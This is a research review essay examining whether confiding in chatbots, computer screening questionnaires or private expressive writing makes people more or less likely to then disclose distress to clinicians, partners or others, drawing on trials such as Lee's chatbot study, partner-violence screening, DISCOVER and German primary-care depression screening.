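In an experiment reported in *Designing a Chatbot as a Mediator for Promoting Deep Self-Disclosure*, Lee, Yamashita and Huang (2020) studied whether people who had confided in a chatbot would let a mental health professional read what they had written. Lee (2021) gives the full account in *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change*.

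The participants were 47 university students in Japan, none in severe distress, who messaged a chatbot for seven to ten minutes a day over four weeks. It asked about their mood and their day, and every other day it asked sensitive questions about subjects such as family, money and depression. One of the three versions made no small talk. The second made small talk that included a few mild remarks about its own supposed experiences. The third described deep feelings and past troubles from an invented life, and occasionally mentioned a psychiatrist it claimed to admire, Dr Yamamoto.

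After three weeks, the chatbot unexpectedly told the students that they would now go back over their earlier answers together and decide which to share with Dr Yamamoto, who could learn about students' mental health and help them if they needed it. Students could edit an answer first or withhold it without penalty.

| Lee's results | No small talk | Some self-disclosure by the chatbot | Much self-disclosure by the chatbot |
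|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answers shared | 91.7% | 91.4% | 93.0% |
| Answers cut down first | 19% | 8% | 6% |
| Answers expanded or clarified first | 8% | 10% | 14% |
| Trust in the psychiatrist (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 5.1 | 6.1 |

Two raters scored each answer from 1 to 3 for the depth of its information, thoughts and feelings, and the scores did not change significantly once the psychiatrist became a reader. With the most self-disclosing chatbot, for example, the feelings score for the sensitive questions averaged 2.3 before and 2.25 after. The design made this result likely, because the students were mostly approving text they had already written. The daily journal entries are better evidence, because the students wrote new ones in the fourth week, and those were about as deep as before. But with only about 16 students per version, the study could easily have missed a modest drop.

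The averages also don't show some edits that a clinician would care about. One student had described at length how a professor had threatened him and demanded impossible hours, but he shared only that he had experienced academic harassment, reported it and received some advice. A woman had told the chatbot how scared and desperate she felt when a former boyfriend sexually abused her, but she shared only a single sentence saying that the abuse had happened. Most such edits kept the facts and removed the feelings, so the psychiatrist would not have learned how badly the events had affected the person.

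Other students added to their answers. One had written vaguely of a burden he could not get rid of. Before sharing this, he added that he and his parent were in conflict over money. Some students said they made such changes so that the psychiatrist would understand them. This is the closest these experiments come to rehearsal, since the students were revising for a person what they had first written for a machine. It fits the idea that chatbots help people find words. However, Lee had no comparison group that wrote to the psychiatrist without first confiding in the chatbot, and such a group might have explained themselves just as well.

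More than 80% of the students said it was easier to discuss sensitive matters with a chatbot than with a person, often because they did not have to worry about the reaction. Yet the researchers had told everyone at the start that the research team would see the conversations. Some students who used the version without small talk saw it as a questionnaire and had no reason to keep their answers from a doctor. Students who used the version that disclosed the most about itself were more likely to feel they had been speaking in private. The request to share their answers surprised six of them. One said she had felt offended at first because she had told the chatbot many secrets, believing the conversation was between the two of them, but she shared her answers anyway.

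Lee concludes that trust in a chatbot can transfer to a professional whom it introduces. The higher trust in the third group is consistent with that, but those students had also heard good things about Dr Yamamoto for three weeks. Lee acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of these mentions from that of the chatbot's stories about itself. Evidence on such stories has since become mixed, and *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* notes research in which even a chatbot's deep self-disclosure did not make users feel closer to it.

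Agreeing to share is also much easier than approaching a clinician. The chatbot raised the subject, chose the psychiatrist and offered to send the text. The students did not have to decide that they needed help or book an appointment, and they never met the psychiatrist. Each received $185 for taking part. Some of those who withheld answers said that they were healthy and had no use for a doctor, which suggests that they saw the request as more about data than care. This consent is stronger evidence than a stated willingness to seek help, because the students released private material, but it is still less than a referral.

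Lee's study would have come much closer to testing rehearsal if it had ended by offering appointments both to its students and to similar students who had never used the chatbot. The researchers could then have compared how many in each group came and what they said. Telling one group about the psychiatrist on the first day would also have helped. If people speak freely because they think no human is listening, that group should have confided less. This matters in practice because it would be wrong for a real service to collect people's secrets for three weeks before telling them that it hoped to share them with a doctor. Lee warns that introducing a real person after users have disclosed could expose their vulnerabilities to abuse.

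### Readiness after one conversation

*Alter egos alter engagement* (You, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) used a more modern system, in which a language model wrote sympathetic replies between nine fixed questions. The questions came from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people work out their own reasons for changing, and the last one asked for a concrete next step. The participants were 96 students, most of them in computer science or engineering. Half answered as themselves, and the other half as someone they knew who might benefit from the conversation.

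Among the 55 students whose conversations the system recorded properly, those who spoke as another person gave longer answers than those who spoke as themselves, typically about 20 words compared with 10, and their answers contained more personal thoughts. Very few answers in either group expressed feelings.

Before and after the conversation, the students also rated how ready they were to address their mental wellbeing and how strongly they intended to. Both ratings rose in both groups, with no detectable difference between the groups. The rise is consistent with the rehearsal hypothesis, but we cannot tell how much of it the chatbot caused, because every student talked to it. Students who spent the same time reading a leaflet or writing a plan on paper might have improved as much. So might students who only filled in the same questionnaire twice, especially if they guessed what the researchers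 hoped to find. Comparing the two groups does not help, because it tests only the effect of speaking as someone else. If anything, the similar gains count against the idea that describing their own troubles made people readier to act, since half of the students had described somebody else's.

Students could also act on their readiness to address their wellbeing without seeing a person, by sleeping more, meditating or opening another chatbot. Willingness to use AI chatbots for mental wellbeing also rose in both groups, and it rose more among the students who had spoken as themselves. Either hypothesis might predict that group's increases in both readiness and willingness after a first session.

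The study by You and colleagues did not follow the students afterwards, and hardly anyone else in this line of research has followed participants past the final questionnaire. In the study by Yokotani and colleagues, the psychologist recommended treatment to some students during the debriefing, but the researchers did not report whether those students took his advice. That experiment could have tested rehearsal without any follow-up, because 28 of the students talked to the machine before they met the psychologist and 27 afterwards. The order made no noticeable difference to rapport, but the published comparison of symptoms combines the two groups, so it does not show whether students who met the machine first told the psychologist more or less. Telling him more would have been direct, if small, evidence for rehearsal, while telling him less would have pointed to substitution.

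## Computer screening and what patients then tell clinicians

Clinics have studied what happens after people confide in a machine more than psychology laboratories have. For decades they have used computer screening, in which patients answer a fixed questionnaire about symptoms or risks on a computer instead of face to face. The answers often go to the doctor just before the appointment, and in some trials researchers recorded the appointment to hear whether those symptoms or risks came up.

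### How much more people admit to a computer

Computer interviewing is about as old as the chatbot. In 1966 the physician Warner Slack and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin described a computer that took patients' medical histories. By 1973 John Greist and colleagues were using a computer to ask patients about suicide, as they reported in *A Computer Interview for Suicide-Risk Prediction*.

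The best-known evidence that computers make people more candid comes from a survey of American teenage boys. Charles Turner and colleagues (1998), in *Adolescent Sexual Behavior, Drug Use, and Violence*, randomly assigned 1,690 boys either to fill in a paper questionnaire or to hear the questions through headphones and answer on a computer. On paper, 1.5% reported sexual contact with another male, compared with 5.5% on the computer. Reports of injecting drugs were also at least three times as common on the computer. Nobody could check the answers, and some boys may have made things up to shock the researchers, but they could have done that on paper too.

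Later experiments support the finding, mainly for the most uncomfortable questions. Timo Gnambs and Kai Kaspar's *Disclosure of Sensitive Behaviors Across Self-Administered Survey Modes* (2015) combined 460 comparisons from experiments with more than 125,000 people. People admitted more socially undesirable behaviour on a computer than on paper, and the gap was widest for highly sensitive behaviour. They admitted no more when the questions were also read aloud, as they were for Turner's participants.

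The advantage is less certain in clinics. In a 2006 trial, *Approaches to screening for intimate partner violence in health care settings*, Harriet MacMillan and colleagues compared several ways of asking women about partner violence in emergency departments, family practices and women's health clinics in Ontario. According to Patient Care, a magazine for doctors, they did not find that computers detected more violence than other methods. Perhaps a patient assumes that someone at the clinic will read her answers however she gives them. The soldiers who left symptoms off an official health form had also expected someone to read their answers.

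### When a clinician sees the answers

Researchers who study partner violence had a practical reason to pass patients' computer answers on to clinicians. *Studies examine the prevalence, impact, and disclosure of domestic violence among women*, a summary from the US agency that funded some of this research, explains that clinicians are reluctant to raise the subject, while fear and shame make abused women unlikely to mention it unless someone asks. *Between Me and The Computer*, by Lauderdale, He and colleagues, points out that emergency staff also concentrate on the problem that brought the patient in, which makes it difficult to ask about violence routinely. A woman willing to tell a computer about the violence could use it to prompt her doctor to ask.

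Rhodes, Drum, Anliker and colleagues tested this idea at an inner-city and a suburban emergency department in *Lowering the threshold for discussion of domestic violence* (2006). They randomly assigned women with non-urgent problems to usual care or a computer questionnaire about their health, and audio-recorded the visits. Eight of the questions were about domestic violence. If a woman answered "yes" to any of them, the program printed an alert for staff to attach to her chart, according to HealthDay's *Computer System Could Alert Docs to Domestic Abuse* (2006). The alert prompted a doctor or nurse practitioner to assess her.

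At the inner-city hospital, computer screening led to more conversations about domestic violence. The subject came up in 56% of recorded visits in the computer group, compared with 45% under usual care. Women disclosed abuse in 14% of visits in the computer group and 8% under usual care, and staff provided some related service in 8% and 4%. But when clinicians had an alert in front of them, they discussed violence only 48% of the time. They were also much less likely to ask women at the suburban hospital, women with private insurance and women with more education.

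A smaller trial in family practice found a similar effect. Ahmad, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2009), in *Computer-assisted screening for intimate partner violence and control*, recruited 293 women at a clinic in Toronto. Recruiters opened an opaque envelope containing each woman's assignment only after she agreed to take part, so they could not steer patients into a particular group. Before seeing the doctor, 144 women answered questions on a computer, which produced a report on several health risks for their medical chart. The other 149 had an ordinary appointment.

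In the recordings, the risk of violence or control by a partner was 1.4 times as likely to come up when the doctor had the report (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 1.9). Doctors with the report were also twice as likely to detect women at risk, but the interval of 0.9 to 4.1 includes anything from a slight decrease to a fourfold increase. Ahmad and colleagues concluded that computer screening "effectively detected" violence, a stronger claim than that interval supports. Patients saw benefits in the screening, although some worried about privacy and that the computer would interfere with their conversation with the doctor.

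Both trials used strong measures, since recordings of visits show directly whether a woman told her doctor about abuse. But neither shows that confiding in the computer made women readier to confide in a person. The women in usual care did not get the computer questionnaire before the visit, and their doctors received no alert. The computer groups may have talked more because they had already put the abuse into words, or because their doctors asked. The second explanation seems enough by itself. Separating the two would require another group of women who answered the questions on the computer but whose doctors did not see the results.

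Talking more with clinicians about violence does not necessarily make women safer, either. MacMillan and colleagues' *Screening for Intimate Partner Violence in Health Care Settings* (2009) reports a trial with more than 6,700 women in Ontario. Half completed a short questionnaire about violence before their appointment, and their clinicians learned of any positive result and decided how to respond. The others completed it after the appointment. The researchers followed women in both groups who had disclosed violence in the past year. Eighteen months later, 46% of the screened women reported further violence, compared with 53% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The screened women's quality of life improved slightly more, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the more than 40% of women who had dropped out.

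That trial tested screening in general, not computer screening specifically, and a conversation with a doctor can do little to prevent further violence, which depends largely on what the partner does. A woman might get advice or a safety plan, or feel less alone, and still be hit again. Screening has a better chance of showing a benefit for depression, because effective treatments exist and a patient who speaks up can receive them.

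### When the next step is left to the person

People usually fill out online depression questionnaires without a doctor involved. They answer about nine questions at home, read a score and perhaps some advice to see a professional, and decide what to do. About a million people a year use the questionnaire on Mental Health America's website, according to *Benefits and harms of internet-based depression screening followed by automated feedback* (Sikorski, 2025).

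*Impact of Mental Health Screening on Promoting Immediate Online Help-Seeking* describes two early findings that looked promising. On a university website, 42% of students who screened positive asked for a referral to the campus clinic. A phone app advised people with high scores to seek help, and a month later about 38% of users without an earlier diagnosis of depression said they had consulted a health professional. Neither figure shows how many would have sought help without the screening.

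In a 2016 randomised trial by Philip Batterham and colleagues, some people received feedback on their online screening results and others received only general advice to seek help. After three months, the feedback had made no significant difference to whether people sought professional help. Sikorski notes that the trial was too small to detect a modest effect, that many participants dropped out, especially those who had received feedback, and that some already had a diagnosis or treatment. Three months is also a short time in which to book and attend an appointment.

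The German DISCOVER trial dealt with most of these problems. Kohlmann, Sikorski and colleagues (2024), in *The efficacy of automated feedback after internet-based depression screening (DISCOVER)*, screened 4,878 adults who had volunteered for a paid online study of stress and wellbeing. They found 1,178 with at least moderate symptoms of depression and no diagnosis or treatment in the past year, and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group received no feedback. Another received standard feedback, which gave the result, recommended a professional assessment and linked to services, including one for booking an appointment. The third received the same information tailored to their symptoms, treatment preferences, health insurance and place of residence.

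| DISCOVER, after six months | No feedback | Standard feedback | Tailored feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sought help from a doctor or mental health professional | 41% | 45% | 49% |
| Sought support from friends, family or a self-help group | 66% | 63% | 68% |
| Received a diagnosis of depression | 13% | 16% | 17% |
| Had psychotherapy or antidepressants | 25% | 29% | 28% |
| Average change in depression score (scale of 0 to 27) | −3.4 | −3.5 | −3.7 |

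None of these differences was statistically significant, but the figures for professional help do rise from left to right, and the trial was designed to detect a difference in symptoms, not in help-seeking. Across the two feedback groups combined, 47% sought professional help, compared with 41% of those without feedback. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −1 to 12 percentage points. The feedback may have had no effect, or it may have led as many as one extra person in eight to seek professional help, but a much larger effect is unlikely.

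One likely reason is that participants learned little from the feedback, since 86% already thought they might be depressed before they saw any result. If confiding in a machine leads people to human help by showing them that a problem is serious, it can't do much for people who already suspect that it is. Participants also made limited use of the feedback. About 95% opened it, but only about a third clicked on any of its links or information boxes.

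The group without feedback also received more attention than someone who fills in a questionnaire on an ordinary website. The researchers conducted diagnostic interviews by telephone with 909 participants across all three groups, so most of the comparison group had also described their symptoms to a human. Participants in any group who reported elevated suicidal thoughts were also shown a message urging them to get help immediately. Nearly half of the participants had had such thoughts on at least several days in the previous fortnight, so many may have seen it. Both features were sensible, and the warning was ethically necessary, but they may have hidden some of the effect that feedback would have had without them.

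For the rehearsal hypothesis, the bigger limitation is that everyone in the trial answered the questionnaire, so the trial tested whether the machine's reply changed what people did, but not whether telling the machine did. Answering might have had its own effect. *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)* (Nadarzynski, Knights and colleagues, 2025) cites two meta-analyses which found that merely asking people about their health or behaviour changes that behaviour slightly. When Sikorski interviewed 26 DISCOVER participants, people who had received feedback and people who had not both said that the questions in particular had made them notice symptoms they had denied or played down. Perhaps some of the 41% who sought professional help without feedback did so because of the questions, but the trial would have needed a group that never saw the questionnaire to show how many.

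In the interviews, some participants also said they felt "not alone", or that someone had finally seen them, although the questionnaire and feedback were automatic. Such relief might make telling a person seem less necessary. If reading the feedback had satisfied people's need to talk, those who received it should have turned to friends and family less often than the others, but they did so about as often. As with professional help, this comparison cannot show whether answering the questions brought relief that kept people from talking.

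Feedback may also have upset some people. *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening* examines the same trial for unwanted effects. One month after screening, suicidal thoughts had become more frequent in 12.3% of those who received standard feedback, 8.1% of those who received tailored feedback and 6.4% of those who received none. Only the difference between standard feedback and none was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant at six months. Because the researchers tested many outcomes and planned this analysis after the trial had begun, the difference could be due to chance. The feedback did not increase wrong diagnoses or unnecessary treatment. Still, a message telling people to see a doctor may not be harmless if they then do not see one.

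### The difference a waiting doctor makes

In the partner-violence trials, passing answers to a clinician led to more conversation, while in DISCOVER, leaving the next step to the person had no clear effect. Part of this difference comes from how much each group still had to do. The women in the emergency department had already recognised some kind of problem, made contact and attended. They only had to speak openly, and a clinician had just received a reminder to ask them. The DISCOVER participants were at home and had to take every step themselves.

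But the trials also differ in other ways. DISCOVER was about depression, whereas a woman who discloses violence may have good reason to fear what her partner will do. The violence trials recorded what people said within an hour or so, but DISCOVER asked people to remember six months of help-seeking. In DISCOVER, even the comparison group had answered the questionnaire. Any of these differences could explain some of the contrast, so a better test would vary only who receives the answers.

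A second German trial did almost exactly that. Löwe, Braunschneider and Kohlmann (2024) describe it in *Depressionsscreening in der Hausarztpraxis*. Researchers gave 8,129 patients in the waiting rooms of 64 general practices a depression questionnaire on a tablet. Of these patients, 1,030 had at least moderate symptoms, no diagnosis or treatment in the past year and no current suicidal intentions. The software randomly assigned them to one of three groups. In the first, nobody received the result. In the second, only the general practitioner (GP) received it, in a letter with recommendations for further assessment and treatment. In the third, the GP received the same letter, and the patient received a leaflet with the result, information about depression and a recommendation to discuss the result with the GP. Doctors and patients had time to read the letter and leaflet before the appointment,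 according to Kreis, König and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness of targeted feedback interventions after depression screening in primary care*.

| What patients later reported | Result to nobody | Result to GP | Result to GP and patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP raised the subject of depression | 27% | 44% | 56% |
| Received information material about depression | 10% | 15% | 31% |
| Offered psychotherapy | 14% | 19% | 23% |
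| Believed, just after the questionnaire, that they were depressed | 32% | 42% | 46% |

Every patient had answered the same questions on a tablet, and many had an appointment in which they could have repeated their answers. When nobody passed the result on, only about a quarter said that their GP had raised depression. The letter to the GP increased this by 17 percentage points, which is strong evidence that it matters who receives the answers. Even with the letter, more than half of patients said that their GP had not raised depression. American emergency staff had ignored the alerts about violence at a similar rate.

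The further increase, from 44% to 56%, is more interesting for the rehearsal hypothesis. The GPs in the last two groups received identical letters and did not know whether the patient had a leaflet, so the difference must have come from the patients. Perhaps those with the leaflet mentioned the result or looked as if they expected to discuss it, and the GP responded. They may also just have remembered the conversation better. Memory certainly affects some of these figures. Patients reported a year later what they had believed just after the questionnaire. Those whose GPs alone had the result gave a higher figure than those in the first group, although neither group had learned anything from the tablet. Presumably what their doctors told them influenced their recollection.

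It is unclear whether GPs or patients raised the subject first. The project report gives how often the GP raised depression, but the Innovationsausschuss beim Gemeinsamen Bundesausschuss (2024), the committee that oversees German public funding for such projects, said that patients raised the results. That would be better evidence for rehearsal, because a patient who brings up her own result is telling a person what she first told a machine, whereas one who answers the doctor's question may only be replying honestly. The published percentages support the project report's wording, though recordings of the appointments would have settled the question.

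The extra conversation did not clearly lead to more care. Löwe and colleagues found no relevant differences in how often GPs offered antidepressants, or in whether patients were treated by a psychiatrist, a psychosomatic specialist or a psychotherapist. Depression scores fell by 4.2 points in each of the first two groups and 4.9 in the third, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the project's own accounts showed higher spending on outpatient psychotherapy when only the GP had received the result, which suggests that a few more patients may have started therapy. A later analysis by Kreis and colleagues found no significant effect of the feedback on total costs or quality of life.

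Some patients may have declined therapy. Löwe and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which only 37% of patients who screened positive accepted treatment, even when it was available immediately. Others may have accepted but been unable to find a therapist, or recovered in the meantime, as many people with moderate symptoms do. Whatever the reason, a machine can help patients talk to their doctors without making them more likely to receive treatment.

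Giving patients their own results has had more effect in a few other trials. In one, an interactive computer program for people who had screened positive in primary care led to more antidepressant prescriptions, but their health did not improve. In another, cardiology patients who received a leaflet, in addition to having their result sent to their cardiologist, searched for more information about depression and were slightly less depressed six months later. Some patients in that trial, unlike those in the general practice trial, already had a known depressive disorder. They may have known where to go once reminded that they needed help.

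These results suggest that where a disclosure goes affects what happens next more than how candid it is. Someone who tells ChatGPT at home about months of despair is much more like a DISCOVER participant than a patient in a waiting room. The chatbot may recommend seeing a doctor, as the DISCOVER feedback did, and can do so more persuasively and more than once. But usually no doctor learns of the conversation unless the person decides to describe it.

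### Replacing the questionnaire with a conversation

Conversational AI could change this kind of screening, because people can explain themselves in their own words and answer clarifying questions. No trial yet seems to have compared it with a questionnaire and measured whether people then told a clinician more. Recent studies have mostly examined whether people would disclose things to a screening chatbot at all.

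In *To Bot or Not to Bot?*, Taylor, Melvin and colleagues tested a chatbot for collecting the information a British mental health service needs for a first assessment. The questions ranged from pets and careers to debt, sexuality, family conflict and drug use. About half of the 236 participants used the chatbot, and the rest filled in online forms. Taylor and colleagues concluded that a chatbot could collect such sensitive information and reduce professionals' workload. However, they had told participants to choose the tool they trusted most, so those who used the chatbot were probably the most comfortable with one. The study shows that some people will confide in an intake chatbot, but it doesn't establish that they confide more than they would on a form.

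If a service adopted such a chatbot, its staff would see the answers, much as the doctors in Toronto did. The Toronto computer gave doctors a reason to start a conversation, but this chatbot would be meant to save professionals from having one, at least at the first assessment. A patient who had described a childhood trauma to the chatbot might find it easier to discuss it with a therapist who had read the account. He might also assume that the therapist already knew and never mention it again, a form of substitution that attendance records would not show.

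Nadarzynski and colleagues came a little closer to studying what people do next. They surveyed 1,287 people in the UK, most of them from ethnic minorities, about chatbots that assess a person's risk of sexually transmitted infections. Participants read scenarios in which a chatbot told them, for example, that their risk was higher or lower than average for their age, and recommended whether to get a test. They then chose what they would expect to do, with options that included visiting a sexual health clinic, ordering a test and doing nothing. These answers are intentions about an imaginary result, and the researchers say that further work must establish whether such chatbots increase testing or the use of health services. About 65% of participants were already comfortable discussing sexual health with a professional, so most had little need to practise with a chatbot first. Someone who ordered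 a home test could also get a diagnosis without telling anyone but the chatbot.

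## Private writing and later talk with other people

In the screening trials, people who answered a computer's questions often got a response, such as a score, a leaflet or a question from a doctor who had seen their answers. People who write in a diary put their distress into words without getting a response, so studies of private writing can help separate the effect of finding the words from the effect of being answered. If writing alone made people more or less willing to talk to others, confiding in a chatbot would probably have some of the same effect, whatever the chatbot replied.

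### Four evenings in a cubicle

Psychologists have studied private writing mainly through expressive writing, in which people write about an upsetting experience over a few short sessions. In the first such experiment, reported in *Confronting a Traumatic Event* (1986), Pennebaker and Beall asked 46 American students to write alone for 15 minutes on four consecutive evenings. They randomly assigned some to describe trivial things, such as their shoes or living room, and the rest to write about their own traumatic experiences. One trauma group wrote only about the facts, another only about their feelings, and a third about both. The researchers chose writing over talking to study disclosure without any social response.

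The students disclosed a great deal. One wrote that she had taught her brother to sail and that he drowned on his first solo outing. Another admitted on the last evening that she was gay. In each of the two groups that described events, more than half of the students wrote at least one very personal essay on a subject they had hardly discussed with anyone. The students left their essays, marked only with a number, in a box, and nobody replied.

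Students who wrote about their feelings were in a worse mood straight afterwards, and any benefit came later. This fits poorly with the fever model, in which disclosure brings relief. Four months on, one student who had written about both facts and feelings reported having finally worked through the pain without talking to anyone. Another now wrote things down whenever they felt worried. Both comments are what we would expect under the substitution hypothesis, although perhaps neither student would have confided in anyone anyway. The follow-up questionnaire also included a question about how much students had discussed the study with other people, but the article does not give their answers.

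After hundreds of experiments, the average benefit of expressive writing looks real but very small. An early meta-analysis of about a dozen studies put it at 0.47 standard deviations. *Experimental disclosure and its moderators* (Frattaroli, 2006) combined 146 randomised studies of disclosure and found an average benefit of about 0.15 standard deviations (a correlation of 0.075). With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person from a typical disclosure group would be doing better than one from its comparison group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if disclosure had no effect.

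The benefit of expressive writing for depression may not last. *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms* (Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling, 2018) combined 39 trials among physically healthy adults. *Training Positive Rumination in Expressive Writing to Enhance Psychological Adjustment* says a recent meta-analysis, apparently this one, found no significant long-term effect on depressive symptoms, though more sessions and more specific topics produced larger effects.

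If putting distress into words relieves it as little as these averages suggest, that alone is unlikely to remove people's reasons for seeking help. Any large effect of chatbots on human contact, in either direction, would probably come from something a diary lacks.

### Why fewer doctor's visits are hard to interpret

The best-known result of the first experiment came from the university health centre's records. Students who wrote about both facts and feelings averaged 0.54 visits for illness both in the eleven weeks before the experiment and in the six months after it. In the other three groups, the average rose from about 0.3 to between 1.3 and 1.6.

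Visits held steady in one group of 11 students and rose in the others, at least partly because the second period was more than twice as long and included the winter. Later summaries by Pennebaker and his colleagues describe this as a reduction in visits. The result is based on about six visits by the group of 11 after the experiment, compared with 16 by the 12 students who had written about trivial things, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

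Harris (2006), in *Does Expressive Writing Reduce Health Care Utilization?*, examined health care use in 30 samples with 2,294 participants. Harris excluded one study as an outlier and grouped the rest by type of participant. Positive numbers mean that people who wrote about stressful experiences used less health care than those who wrote about neutral topics or did not write.

| Participants | Studies | Reduction in health care use, in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) |
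|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 13 | 0.16 (0.02 to 0.31) |
| People with medical conditions | 6 | 0.21 (−0.02 to 0.43) |
| People selected for stress or other psychological factors | 10 | 0.06 (−0.12 to 0.24) |

Harris concluded that writing reduces health care use in healthy people but not in people with medical conditions or people selected for psychological reasons. The evidence for the second part is weak, because the estimated effect for people with medical conditions is the largest of the three, though less certain. People selected for psychological reasons are probably the most like those who confide in chatbots about their distress, and their use of health care hardly changed. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that confiding in a chatbot replaces human help. But total visits include those for sore throats and those for panic attacks, so a fall in one could hide a rise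 in the other.

Even a clear fall in doctor visits would have several possible explanations. The writers might have been healthier. They might have had less need to talk to someone, if they used to see the doctor about headaches when they were really worried about a divorce. Or they might have stayed away because they expected to be well. Pennebaker and Beall told their students after the last session that writing might improve their health, and acknowledged that this could have influenced the number of visits.

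If illness fell along with visits, better health is the likelier explanation for the drop in visits. If people were as ill as before but saw the doctor less, writing may have replaced care they needed. In the first experiment, students who wrote only about their feelings reported fewer kinds of health problem afterwards, but visited the health centre at least as often as those who had described their shoes. After three 20-minute writing sessions, older patients at an American primary care clinic used half as much outpatient care as the comparison group, but their symptoms barely improved. Here writing seems more likely to have replaced care, though some of the visits they didn't make might have done them little good. Harris concluded that the significance of these effects for people's health is unknown.

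The records are even less informative about professional help for distress. Only one of Pennebaker and Beall's 46 students visited the counselling centre for psychological reasons during the year, so even if writing had doubled the use of counselling, or ended it, the researchers could not have detected the change.

### Couples who wrote, and what they said to each other

Very few experiments have recorded what people say to one another after writing in private. In the best of them, *How Do I Love Thee?*, Slatcher and Pennebaker (2006) recruited 86 student couples who exchanged instant messages every day. One partner in each couple was randomly assigned to write about either their deepest thoughts and feelings about the relationship or their daily activities, for 20 minutes on each of three days. The couples forwarded their messages to the researchers for ten days, so that their conversations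 before and after the writing could be compared.

| Result | Wrote about the relationship | Wrote about daily activities |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion words, before and after (% of words) | 4.51 → 4.94 | 4.39 → 4.31 |
| Negative emotion words, before and after (% of words) | 1.84 → 2.36 | 1.91 → 1.97 |
| Couples still together after three months | 77% | 52% |

Having one partner write about the relationship led couples to use more emotional language with each other. The other partner's use of positive words increased about as much as the writer's. Negative words increased only in couples where the man wrote. Similarly, adolescent boys seemed to benefit most from practising online before opening up in person.

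This is good evidence for something like rehearsal, because the researchers assigned the writing at random and then observed real conversations. It also counts against the simplest version of substitution, in which people who have written about their feelings have less to say to anyone else. If that were generally true, the conversations should have contained less emotional language.

The result may not apply widely, though. These people already messaged their partners every day, so they didn't have to find someone to tell or decide to tell them. They were writing about the relationship, which made their partner the obvious person to discuss it with. A student who writes about being abused as a child has no such obvious person to tell. Counting emotion words is also a crude measure of disclosure, because a message like "love you, night" gets a high score but reveals little.

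The difference in break-ups is striking, but with so few couples, the data are compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about 5 to 44 percentage points. More positive language statistically accounted for part of the difference, but the researchers did not control how positively couples wrote, so happier couples may have both used more positive words and stayed together. Slatcher and Pennebaker also note that thinking hard about the relationship might have worked as well as writing about it.

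Other evidence about social life after writing is mixed. Pennebaker and Graybeal (2001), in *Patterns of Natural Language Use*, reported that the language people used in writing experiments was associated with changes in their social interactions outside the laboratory. This is weaker evidence that writing affects social life than a comparison between people who wrote and people who did not. Kacewicz, Slatcher and Pennebaker, in *Expressive Writing*, mention that laid-off professionals found new jobs sooner after writing, but that people's reports of their own social behaviour showed few reliable changes. Writing may change social life in ways that people don't notice, or it may usually change little.

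*Emotional Processing of Traumatic Events* (Slatcher and Pennebaker, 2005) describes Bernard Rimé's suggestion that even private disclosure, such as writing, relieves the stress of keeping something back and so frees a person to become more involved with others. If so, writing should most help people who have kept a secret. But the same chapter reports that people who had never disclosed their traumas gained no more in health from writing than people who had, and it calls the idea that writing works by ending such inhibition "unproven".

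Another experiment in the chapter casts doubt on the claim that people benefit from finding words for their own troubles. Students with a history of trauma wrote either about that trauma or about someone else's as though it were theirs, and the two groups benefited equally. A study by You et al. found much the same when students spoke to a chatbot as if they were someone else. Neither study measured whether people could later describe their own problem to a doctor, when having the words ready should matter most.

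### Whether it matters that someone will read it

Expressive writing is slightly less private than a diary. *Helping students through expressive writing* points out that people in these experiments may imagine an audience or expect the researchers to read their work. Citing research by Radcliffe and colleagues, it argues that this makes the writing an act of disclosure, unlike keeping a journal. Pennebaker and Beall's students could have kept their essays, but they handed in 174 of 184. Disclosing something is easy when the writing goes into an anonymous box, and that may also help explain why the students in Lee's study agreed so readily to share what they had told a chatbot.

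One experiment suggests that an anonymous reader makes little difference, at least in the short term. According to Kacewicz and colleagues, some students wrote on paper that they would hand to the experimenter, while others used a child's "magic pad", which erases the writing when its plastic sheet is lifted. The two groups did not differ in their bodily responses or in how they said they felt. People may still censor themselves for a reader, however. In workshops where participants "wrote" with a finger and left no trace, several said they swore more, and many women felt freer to express their most secret thoughts.

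Sharing private writing with people in the same room can affect how the writer fares. Kacewicz and colleagues describe a study of Israelis with post-traumatic stress disorder who wrote about their traumas and then had to read and discuss their writing in a group. Five weeks later, they reported more symptoms. Several later studies of people with such symptoms left out the public reading and had better results. But *Helping students through expressive writing* cites therapist-led treatments in which patients wrote with the intention of sharing, and their post-traumatic and depressive symptoms declined. A therapist does much more than read, so we cannot credit the improvement to sharing alone. Still, the contrast fits the idea that people learn from how a listener responds when they disclose something, which they cannot do with a diary.

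Writing experiments provide only limited evidence about chatbots because participants receive no replies. The experiments therefore cannot test whether a calm response makes people less afraid of telling a friend, or whether a chatbot's explanation makes them take a problem more seriously.

### What changes when the diary answers

A chatbot answers, usually with sympathy, and often ends by inviting the user to say more. Many chatbots also remember earlier conversations. A few experiments have added one or another of these features to private writing, with varied results.

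Automatic feedback can change what people write. In *Linguistically tailored video feedback*, 281 people wrote on three days while software counted their emotional words. Some received feedback on how much emotion they had expressed, with or without suggestions for processing it. Both kinds of feedback led people to express more emotion overall and more positive emotion, but not more negative emotion. A chatbot might likewise lead people to express more than they would on a blank page, while steering them away from their worst feelings. If so, users could bring a doctor a longer account that understates how bad things are.

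But a reply does not necessarily make people feel better. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, participants wrote for 15 minutes about a stressful event, and some then received a message supposedly from another participant. Messages that helped them see the event differently could reduce distress, but messages of emotional support helped no more than receiving no message. Carbone and Loewenstein's survey of online confessions had similar results.

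Guidance during writing can do harm. Young adults who received instant messages from therapists while writing about unresolved stress were worse off on several measures six weeks later than people who had written without guidance. The interruptions may have kept them from working through the experience. A chatbot also interrupts, although users can choose when to send a message and can ignore the answer.

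So a sympathetic reply may add little to recovery, but it could still affect whom people turn to next. Someone who writes in a diary and wants an opinion, or wants to know that another mind has understood, has to go to a person. Someone who writes to a chatbot gets an answer at once. The couples who talked more after writing may have been left wanting a response that only their partner could give, and this is the main reason not to assume that confiding in a chatbot would also lead people to talk more.

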